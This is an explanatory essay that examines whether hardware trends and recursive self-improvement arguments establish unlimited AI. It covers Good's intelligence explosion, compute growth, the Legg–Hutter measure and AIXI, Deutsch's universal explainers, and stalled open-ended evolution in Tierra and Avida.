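# Open-ended or unlimited artificial intelligence, and why hardware trends do not establish it

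## The claim and the words it uses

Open-ended or unlimited artificial intelligence is a hypothetical AI system, or line of systems, that keeps increasing its own abilities without reaching a level where the increase has to stop. The word "open-ended" comes from the study of evolution, a process that has produced new forms of life for billions of years. The case for such a machine usually starts from a 1965 argument that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one, and from the rapid improvement of computer hardware, which writers such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil have extrapolated decades ahead.

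People who find the idea of unlimited AI convincing tend to argue that computers keep getting faster, faster computers make better AI, better AI improves itself, and so nothing limits further progress. The words "faster", "better" and "improves" can each mean several things, and it is easy to switch between meanings without noticing.

### Good's argument

The 1965 argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and could design a machine better than itself. Good concluded directly from this that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence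 explosion" and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Much of Good's claim is true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at engineering. His claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs an argument. An explosion requires each new machine to bring the next gain soon enough, and make it large enough, for the gains to build on each other, and Good gave no reason to think they would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes Good's sentence and answers that the explosion may not follow, because good ideas may get harder to find as research goes on, or the machines may run short of something they cannot supply for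 themselves, such as chips or data.

In 1962, B. V. Bowden argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be poor value, but thought it "fairly probable" that an ultraintelligent one could be built for twice the money. He did not explain the figure, which is a guess about how much intelligence extra resources add. Much of the later dispute is about that relationship.

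Nor did he rely on speed. He expected computers to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain, and still thought that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do a vast number of things in parallel, most likely as an artificial neural network. (He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.)

Good's conclusion compares machines with people. His paper allows that machines could far surpass every human thinker, improve for a while longer, and then stop. Later retellings are often stronger. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes the view as an explosion to "ever-greater levels of intelligence", which readers can easily take to mean "without limit", a claim Good never argued for.

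### Compute, hardware and software

Specialists call computation "compute" when they discuss it as a resource. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the word can mean chips alone, chips together with the software and infrastructure around them, or a measure of how many calculations a processor can perform. Here, it means the number of arithmetic operations available to a system.

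Moore's law is a narrower claim about how many transistors, the tiny switches that make up a processor, fit on a chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components manufacturers could economically fit on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. The law does not cover how fast the transistors switch, how many chips people buy or how good their programs are. Clock speeds, for example, stopped climbing steeply in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept rising. The law describes what the industry has achieved, and no physical principle guarantees the next doubling.

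The number of chips people buy has mattered a great deal for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, finds that the compute used to train them has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and only partly because hardware improved. Moore's law alone does not explain this growth. A doubling every two years is about 1.4-fold a year, which multiplies the starting amount by 32 over a decade, whereas 4.4-fold a year multiplies it by more than two million.

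Software has improved as well. Cunningham and colleagues measure this by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better methods cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so the same computer could now train such a model in one seven-hundredth of the time. Researchers combine hardware and software in a single measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A laboratory with ten times the chips and software ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute.

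The 700-fold figure measures how much cheaper GPT-2 has become, not how intelligent it is. The cheaper model is no more capable than the original, and how much more capable the savings can make a new model is a separate question.

Developers use compute both to train a model and to run it. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, describes training as the process in which a model learns to recognise patterns and make predictions from massive datasets. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, called inference, means applying those weights to new questions. Inference normally doesn't change the weights, so the same model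 doing the same calculation on a faster chip gives the same answer sooner.

Compute at the time of use still matters. A model often does better when it can write out many intermediate steps before it answers, and the safety report attributes much of the progress since January 2025 to this technique and to later stages of training, rather than to larger models alone. The capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) has also grown faster than the stock of hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the growth at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

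### Recursive self-improvement

The modern name for Good's loop is recursive self-improvement, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. Everyone who uses the phrase means some feedback from what AI can do to how AI gets better, but usage is otherwise inconsistent. Two researchers who co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues sorted well-known users of the phrase by what they mean, in a note on the paper. Both work at METR, which measures the abilities and risks of advanced AI. For Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, any feedback counts. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the yearly growth rate keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for full autonomy.

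Favaro and Clark define recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) as an AI system designing and developing its own successor entirely by itself. They add, "We are not there yet". Clark also uses the term more broadly. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes Clark's newsletter of the same month, which describes a "maximalist" version, in which a system designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" version, in which the laboratories' productivity gains compound.

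Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on which of these meanings one picks. The Associated Press reported, in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), that Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. This qualifies as recursive self-improvement if any feedback counts, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the agency that a kind of it had been going on for years, because programmers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Recursive self-improvement has not happened if the phrase means full autonomy.

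Autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. Progress in a laboratory with no human researchers could slow down if each improvement took more work than the last, and progress in a laboratory full of people could speed up because their tools kept improving.

METR's researchers responded by giving up "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. The phrase is too common to avoid, so this report uses it broadly to mean that a system's work on its own software, training or successor raises its later abilities, and that each gain helps produce the next. This definition leaves open how strong the effect is. This report calls the strong case self-sustaining acceleration, a term from Cunningham and colleagues. It means that progress keeps speeding up through its own feedback, with no added hardware or human researchers.

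In this report, "intelligence explosion" has roughly Good's meaning, a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, caused by machines designing better machines. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. That is a far stronger condition than anything Good described, and a reader of both could easily take evidence for Good's explosion as evidence for theirs.

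### Three claims

Someone who predicts an unlimited AI usually claims that AI will greatly exceed people, that its progress will drive further progress, and that its growth has no limit. Good argued for the first two claims. The third is different in kind, because it means that AI would eventually pass every level of ability anyone could name, rather than just the human level, even by a wide margin.

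A made-up example shows how far apart they are. Let $I$ be a machine's ability, on a scale where the best human scores 1, and suppose that some fact about the world caps the score at 1,000. Let the machine do all the work of improving itself, on fixed hardware, according to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^2\left(1 - \frac{I}{1000}\right)$$

with time in years. The machine starts level with people and improves at a rate of about 100% a year. By the time it is ten times as able as they are, the rate is about 990% a year, and it goes on rising until the machine reaches 500, a year and two days after the start. Three days later the score is 999. It never passes 1,000. Here AI greatly exceeds people and its progress feeds on itself, violently, and there is a limit all the same. So neither of the first two claims implies the third, and the two together don't either.

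Without the cap, the equation is $dI/dt = I^2$, and ability goes to infinity at exactly one year. But the capped and uncapped machines reach ten times the human level within a day of each other, so someone watching them for the first ten months would struggle to tell them apart.

Real limits may be mundane. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency today, improvements can at most double their efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot, so a limit on one part does not prove that the whole is near its limit. But it does mean that an acceleration can be real and self-sustaining for a time and still end.

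The infinities in this literature often come from equations like the uncapped one. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes one from 2019 by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who wrote of "singularities" with unbounded machine intelligence or unbounded economic growth in finite time. David Roodman, whose model of economic history also runs to infinity when projected forward, said the real outcome would not be infinite, though "it could be big". The economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" for the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year, so the word covers both a high growth rate and an actual infinity.

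Someone can take self-improvement seriously without accepting the third claim. Favaro and Clark think full autonomy could arrive before most institutions are ready for it, but in one of the possible futures they describe, today's exponential curves flatten out. They consider this unlikely because they have not yet seen the curves start to flatten.

These distinctions have become practical in late 2026. AI laboratories now name self-improvement as a goal, and OpenAI has announced an automated "research intern". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they would earlier have in two. Such figures bear on whether AI progress speeds up further progress. They do not show that progress has no limit, though people may be tempted to read them that way.

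## What "unlimited intelligence" could mean

Someone who calls an intelligence unlimited could mean any of five things:

- its ability never stops rising;
- its ability eventually passes every level anyone could name;
- its ability becomes infinite by some date;
- no kind of problem is beyond it;
- it is so far above people that they could not see its limit, even if it had one.

Taken literally, the claim that AI's growth has no limit means that AI will eventually pass every level, but it is easy to offer evidence for one of the other meanings instead. Three simple curves are enough to distinguish rising for ever, passing every level and becoming infinite. The meanings that involve problems and observers need a different kind of argument.

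### Three curves

Suppose that from year 1 a system's ability, on some scale, is $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the time in years. It scores 0 in year 1, 0.5 in year 2, 0.9 in year 10 and 0.999 in year 1,000. The system would score higher on each test than on the one before, however long the testing continued, but it would never reach 1.

Now suppose that ability is $\log t$, using logarithms to base 10. The score is 1 in year 10, 2 in year 100 and 3 in year 1,000, so each point takes ten times as long to gain as the one before. The score still has no ceiling, and it reaches 50 in year $10^{50}$. A system that had followed this curve since the Big Bang would now score slightly more than 10, and for its first seven years it would have trailed the system that never reaches 1. A system can therefore be useless even if its ability has no limit, and if a score of 1 represents something impressive enough,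 a limited system can be formidable.

The curve $1/(1-t)$ starts at 1 when $t = 0$ and takes six months to double. It reaches 10 with about five weeks of the year left, and 1,000 with less than nine hours left. It passes every finite level before the year ends, and at $t = 1$ the formula divides by zero. The uncapped self-improving machine in the earlier example follows this curve.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model of an intelligence explosion also reaches infinity in a finite time. According to Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence in the model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026, whereas the actual population late that year is a little over eight billion.

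Growth can also be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example $dA/dt = A \log A$, where $A$ is ability and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. A system that starts at 2 on this curve reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 thousand trillion after four. The curve eventually outgrows any exponential, but its value is finite on every date. Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than those that reach infinity. Ord quotes him as saying "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People who use equations that reach infinity usually think the equations describe part of the rise well and fail before the end.

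Growth that never stops does not by itself make a system unlimited. For example, $1 - 1/t$ keeps rising as $t$ increases from 1, but it never reaches 1. To know whether a rising curve has a ceiling, we need to know something about what it measures.

### Games with a best player

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, considers whether intelligence has an upper limit in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in roughly Good's sense, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. He then looks at worlds so simple that the most intelligent behaviour is clear.

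Suppose the world consisted entirely of tic-tac-toe games. Several perfect strategies exist, and programs can easily learn them by playing against themselves. Nobody in this world can behave more intelligently than a player who follows a perfect strategy. A faster computer would make the same moves sooner, but Hutter does not count that as more intelligence.

Chess also has a perfect strategy. In principle, a player could find it by following every possible line of play to the end of the game and then working backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. In practice, there are too many lines for anyone to do this. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player, and it is easy to design games for which there is certainly too little. Chess programs could therefore keep improving indefinitely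 without ever reaching perfect play.

The real world is much richer than chess, perhaps without limit. Hutter thinks intelligence in the real world could also be unlimited, but that this does not follow from the world's richness, because there is a measure of intelligence on which even the real world has a best possible player.

### The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI

Hutter developed the measure with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) first defines intelligence in words, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. Mazes, exams and board games can all be environments. The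 agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so choosing what to reward sets its goal.

The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$. Each $\mu$ is an environment in $E$, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that $\pi$ collects in $\mu$, averaged over chance outcomes. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

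Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

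The score lies between 0 and 1 for two reasons. First, no environment pays less than 0 or more than 1 in total. Second, the weights add up to no more than 1. To see why, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting one particular program of $K$ bits is $2^{-K}$. The scheme does not allow one complete program to be the beginning of another, so the tosses can produce at most one of them, and the chances cannot add up to more than 1. (The highest possible score is actually lower than 1, because some environments pay nothing whatever the agent does.)

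Legg and Hutter capped the total reward for convenience. They wanted a single number that did not depend on how many turns were counted, and a cap was the simplest way to get it. The number of turns matters because an agent that settles early for moderate rewards does better over 100 turns than one that explores first and earns more later, but worse over 1,000. The upper limit of 1 on $\Upsilon$ therefore follows from the definition and is not evidence about how much room for improvement exists in the world.

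The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well across many environments. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined, is at the top. It works out how likely each environment in $E$ is, given the environment's simplicity and everything that has happened so far. It then goes through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment, and even if $K$ were known, the rest of the calculation would be far too large to carry out.

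Perfect here means making the best use of the evidence, which doesn't guarantee success. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player says "Yes", but on the thirteenth "Yes" the man shoots the player. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "No" and live. AIXI would presumably say "Yes" and die, because it has only its observations and its preference for simple explanations to go on.

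The measure is hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the score but never finish. $K$ also depends on the machine that runs the programs, much as the length of a text depends on the language, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is no particular reason to use these weights, and other weights would give other rankings.

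### The same progress on different scales

Even if everyone accepted the ranking, they would still have to choose a numerical scale for it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence at time $t$ is simply $t$, on a scale where perfect play is 1. At $t = 1$ it plays perfectly and stops improving, so there is no explosion. If the same program is instead scored by $1/(1-I)$, where $I$ is the old score, then 0.5 becomes 2, 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The new score is infinite at $t = 1$, even though the program has played the same games.

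Both scales put every program in the same order, so we can't use the ranking to decide which is right. Hutter prefers the original scale because a program scoring 0.501 seems to him only slightly more intelligent than one scoring 0.5, and the perfect player does not seem infinitely more intelligent than either. He admits that such intuitive arguments are hard to make rigorous.

Engineers use a very similar rescaling. If $I$ is the share of tasks that a system does correctly, then $1/(1-I)$ is the average number of tasks per failure. Ord uses a measure of this kind, the mean time between failures, to make the same point as Hutter. The table shows a made-up system on three scales.

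| Share of tasks done correctly | Tasks per failure | Logarithm of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 4 |

If the system moves down one row a year, its progress slows almost to a stop by the first measure, is exponential by the second and is steady by the third. If it stops making mistakes altogether, the first column reads 100% and the other two are infinite. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way one measures. The equations for a black hole that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 had such an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that nothing infinite happens there.

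Real measurements have the same problem. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so as chess programs have steadily gained Elo points, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but Ord points out that such a system could still lack abilities outside the test.

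He also finds that when a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. People who disagree about whether to take logarithms will therefore still agree about whether and when growth reaches infinity. They will disagree only if one of their scales squeezes an endless range into a finite one, as percentages do. Someone who predicts infinite intelligence has to explain why we should use the endless scale, and there is no agreed way to do that.

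Rescaling also cannot put any agent above AIXI, because the best possible agent, if one exists, is still the best when its score changes from 1 to infinity. This makes AIXI a better argument for a ceiling than the maximum score of 1. But the argument depends on the ranking that puts AIXI on top, and that ranking depends on the weights.

A ceiling on intelligence might not matter much in practice. Hutter argues that numerical progress near the top must be small, but adds that a tiny advantage could still determine which agent survives or gains power. He compares this to a race in which a split second decides who takes the whole prize, though he calls the analogy weak. A better example is a job of 10,000 steps that a single mistake ruins. A system that gets 99.99% of steps right completes the job 37% of the time. Increasing its accuracy by 0.009 percentage points, to 99.999%, raises its success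 rate to 90%.

How far people are below the ceiling also matters a lot. If we are far below it, an AI could become so much more intelligent than us that the ceiling would make no difference to us. If we are close to it, even a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. Hutter doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals but cannot rule it out. He notes that dogs are more intelligent than worms, and people than dogs, and sees no good reason for the series to end with us.

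A real system might also stop improving long before it reached any ceiling on intelligence itself. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best a neural network can do with a given amount of compute, and gaps in the available training data. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at quite different levels of intelligence.

### A mind that no problem escapes

"Unlimited" can also describe the range of problems a mind can handle. The simplest version, a machine that can solve every problem, fails when stated precisely. Majumdar (2026) points out in *The Relativity of AGI* that "every problem" would include ones no program can solve, such as determining for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If we exclude those problems, we are only claiming that the machine is good at the ones we kept.

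The physicist David Deutsch has a more careful version of the idea. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. In his view, a machine that could really think would be another universal explainer, and no mind could have a wider range. It would still have to obey the laws of physics. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) quotes him as saying that explanatory knowledge gives people a power to transform nature that is limited "only by universal laws".

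Half of Deutsch's argument in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) concerns hardware. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Brains are universal, so another mind's hardware could be better only in speed or memory, and people can add both. Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, once technology has evened out speed and memory.

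The other half is about explanations. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that this is impossible, in a passage from the book that the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. If the trouble is speed or memory, he argues, computers will help, as pencil and paper always have. If no amount of help would be enough, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

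This goes much further than Turing's result about universal computers. Turing showed that one machine can carry out any computation if somebody gives it the right program. He did not show that the machine can find the program. In a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, hosted by Joseph Walker (*David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*), Deutsch remarks that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. The chip lacks knowledge. A universal explainer could create the knowledge it needs by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Turing's result is a theorem, but Deutsch says "My guess is" when he claims that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer.

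Most objections concern the gap between running a program and understanding something. Suppose a far superior mind has a theory, and a person with unlimited time and paper works through every step of that mind's computation. The person has reproduced the thought but may have no idea what it was about. One participant in the forum discussion says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but the child would not have known why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. Another argues that a limit on quantity can amount to a limit on kind, because a brain can't entertain a theory too large for it to hold. Deutsch's supporters answer that we can build more memory whenever we need it. But then the enlarged system may be what understands the theory, and what the unaided person understands is still in doubt.

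Another difficulty is that if there were ideas people could not have, we would not be able to list them, so our failure to think of an example proves little. Deutsch grants that experiment could not refute his view. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview, *David Deutsch – AI, America, Fun, & Bayes*, he says that people who call a problem insoluble owe an explanation of why it is, and that they have only bad ones. He says that real proofs of impossibility, such as those for undecidable propositions in mathematics, stop us from calculating certain answers but not from understanding the subject. The distinction is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that every problem can be solved and keeping only the hope that we can always understand why some can't.

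Patel asks Deutsch about differences between people. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks like finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says that nothing in their hardware prevents it, unless they have brain damage. He says they lack knowledge and a culture that makes them want it, just as a friend of his will never learn Mandarin because he will never want to enough. Patel responds that identical twins who grew up in different families have IQ scores that correlate at 0.8. Deutsch replies that some trait nobody has thought to measure could lead different parents to treat such twins alike. That is possible, but the answer is weak without a candidate for the trait.

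Even if Deutsch is right, a universal explainer, meaning a mind that can solve any kind of problem, may improve slowly or stop improving. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* says that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors could think but made almost no progress, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If people are unlimited in this sense now, they were unlimited then too. His argument also doesn't support fears or hopes of a machine far above us, because it puts such a machine on our level.

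### Too far above us to judge

Deutsch's view also rules out the last meaning of "unlimited", a mind so advanced that people could not tell whether it had a limit. Hutter takes that possibility seriously and imagines a fixed amount of matter turning into better and better computers, inhabited by software minds. People outside would at first record what happened and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until their recorders were too slow. The minds inside would have good reason to compress their data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. Hutter doubts that the people outside would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

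A limit that nobody can see may still exist. A beginner at chess loses every game to a good club player, a grandmaster or the best program in the world, so all three look unbeatable to the beginner. A perfect player would look the same, even though it could not improve and the other three could. The beginner's losses show only that the beginner is much weaker than these opponents.

In *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson questions whether understanding would break down as completely as Hutter expects. Change was faster among farmers than among foragers, and faster still in industrial cities, and it got harder for outsiders to follow. But Hanson observes that there was never a sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible. His cases all involve humans understanding other humans, so they show that faster change need not produce such a boundary, but they are weaker evidence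 about minds unlike ours.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Most of these arguments assume that intelligence is a single quantity. Legg and Hutter count it as a strength of their measure that it compares all agents "on a single scale". The assumption has some basis in people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Machines need not follow this pattern. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could only play chess.

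Pinker rejects this view altogether. In the conversation that Walker hosted, he calls intelligence a gadget, a mechanism or set of mechanisms that solves certain problems in certain surroundings and may fail at others. He denies that it is a substance engineers could purify and pour into a computer until the computer surpassed Einstein. He expects specialised systems to remain more efficient than one that does everything. Deutsch disagrees because general-purpose chips became so cheap that they replaced the special circuits in washing machines.

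Majumdar makes the objection mathematically. He defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, how results are scored and what resources are available, and argues that the term has no definite meaning without these. Suppose one system does 90% of mathematical tasks and 40% of household tasks correctly, while a second does 60% and 80%. If the two kinds of task count equally, the second system scores higher, by 70% to 65%. If mathematics makes up four fifths of the total, the first scores higher, by 80% to 64%. The Legg–Hutter measure gets a single scale by fixing the weight given to each task, so anyone who doubts those weights has reason to doubt the scale.

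Researchers also disagree about whether a measure of intelligence should count the resources a system uses. According to Ord, the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new abilities, so a system that needs less data or computation is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. A system that keeps improving by using more computers therefore becomes more intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but might not by Chollet's.

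A machine could still be better than people at everything we care about. If it beats us at every task, it beats us however the tasks are weighted, so Good's claim that machines could surpass us in every intellectual activity doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Claims about how much more intelligent a machine is do require one. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but asks for clarification when people claim that AI has become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. That figure is what you get by doubling a quantity every two years for fifty years, and anyone making the claim would first have to say which quantity doubled.

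One measure of ability could also grow without limit while others stop improving. Ord considers what would happen if effective compute became infinite. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and he thinks performance may level off on tasks without such a check. A system with infinite effective compute could then still be worse than a person at some kinds of work.

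## What open-ended evolution is and why artificial worlds ran dry

Evolution on Earth is the standard example of an open-ended process. It has run for about four billion years, and by one estimate there are around a trillion microbial species alone. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to recreate lifelike processes in software, robots and chemistry, have built small digital worlds in the hope that evolution inside them would keep producing new things as it does on Earth. It usually did so at first and then stopped.

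Nobody has shown that life will keep producing new forms. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) reports that most scientists assume it will, because the mechanisms that drove evolution in the past still seem to be at work. But a mechanism can keep running after it has produced everything it can. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry studied the largest steps in evolution, in which separate organisms joined to form a new kind that reproduces as a whole. They thought these steps could easily not have happened, and that there may be no more of them.

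Earth is also a biased sample. Standish notes in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003) that we could only observe a planet on which evolution led to complex life. If it had stalled at microbes, nobody would be here to observe it. Earth's history therefore has to include a rise in complexity, even if such rises are extremely rare.

### Tierra and Avida

Around 1990, the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a system whose organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves. Ray wrote the first one, 80 instructions long, in a simplified machine language with 32 possible instructions. It and its descendants filled a block of computer memory, and the system then deleted older programs to make room for new ones. Random errors made some offspring slightly different from their parents. Ray didn't specify what the programs should turn into. They competed for processor time, and those that copied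 themselves faster left more descendants.

They began by getting faster. Then, as *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) recounts, parasites appeared, short programs that could reproduce only with the help of longer "hosts". Some hosts became resistant, and "hyperparasites" evolved that used the parasites to reproduce. Some hyperparasites could do this only in cooperation with others of their kind. Ray had put none of this into the ancestor, and the results greatly excited artificial-life researchers.

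Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and colleagues later built Avida, which works in a similar way but rewards a program with extra processor time if it solves problems the experimenter has chosen, such as arithmetic operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to show that complex behaviour can evolve by way of simpler behaviour.

According to Standish, both systems produced a rich variety of organisms at first, but new kinds gradually stopped appearing. The usual explanation is that their environments were simple, so the programs soon ran out of things to adapt to.

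Standish measured this in Tierra. He estimated a program's complexity from how many different programs behave the same way, rather than from its length, because much of a long program may be junk. There are $32^{80}$ possible programs of 80 instructions. If $32^{20}$ of them behave identically, then 20 instructions' worth of the program is free to vary, and its complexity is the other 60. He pitted programs against each other in pairs to decide which ones behaved identically, which left 26 types.

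Standish's run lasted six billion instructions. He gave longer programs proportionally more processor time so that length would not be a handicap. Programs grew to as many as 526 instructions, but their complexity did not grow. The ancestor scored about 70, and none of the other 25 types scored higher. One that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions was 397 instructions long and scored 34. Standish warns that this was not an especially long run, and that complexity might take much longer to build up in the junk.

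### Counting the innovations that last

A measurement designed for Tierra can't be used to compare it with a forest, so *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses statistics meant to work for any evolving system, natural or artificial. It assumes that an innovation matters if it lasts. It divides each system into types, such as genotypes or families of animals, and gives every type a counter that goes up by one for each time step in which the type exists.

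Suppose the three types present have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps. The diversity is 3, and the mean activity, the average of the counters, is 5. Another statistic, new activity, covers only types that have recently become old enough to count as successful. If it is above zero, useful innovations are still arriving.

A type can also last through luck. To allow for this, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the artificial world they tested. The shadow has the same mutation rate as the real run, and its births and deaths happen at the same moments, but chance alone decides which individuals reproduce. A type that lasts much longer than types in the shadow was probably well adapted.

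They found three kinds of long-term behaviour. The shadow showed no adaptive activity. In Echo, a world by the computer scientist John Holland whose agents fight, trade and mate, useful innovations kept arriving but diversity stayed within bounds. In the fossil record of roughly the last half a billion years, useful innovations also kept arriving, and diversity kept growing. Later versions of the scheme have four classes, the last of which is this unbounded growth. Standish wrote in *Diversity Evolution* that no artificial system examined so far had achieved unbounded growth, while the biosphere, and possibly the human economy, had. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* lists Tierra among the systems that failed to achieve it.

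The comparison is not entirely fair. Bedau and colleagues had no shadow for the fossils, so they took a family's presence in the record as evidence that it was well adapted. A finite record can also show only that diversity was still growing when the record ended.

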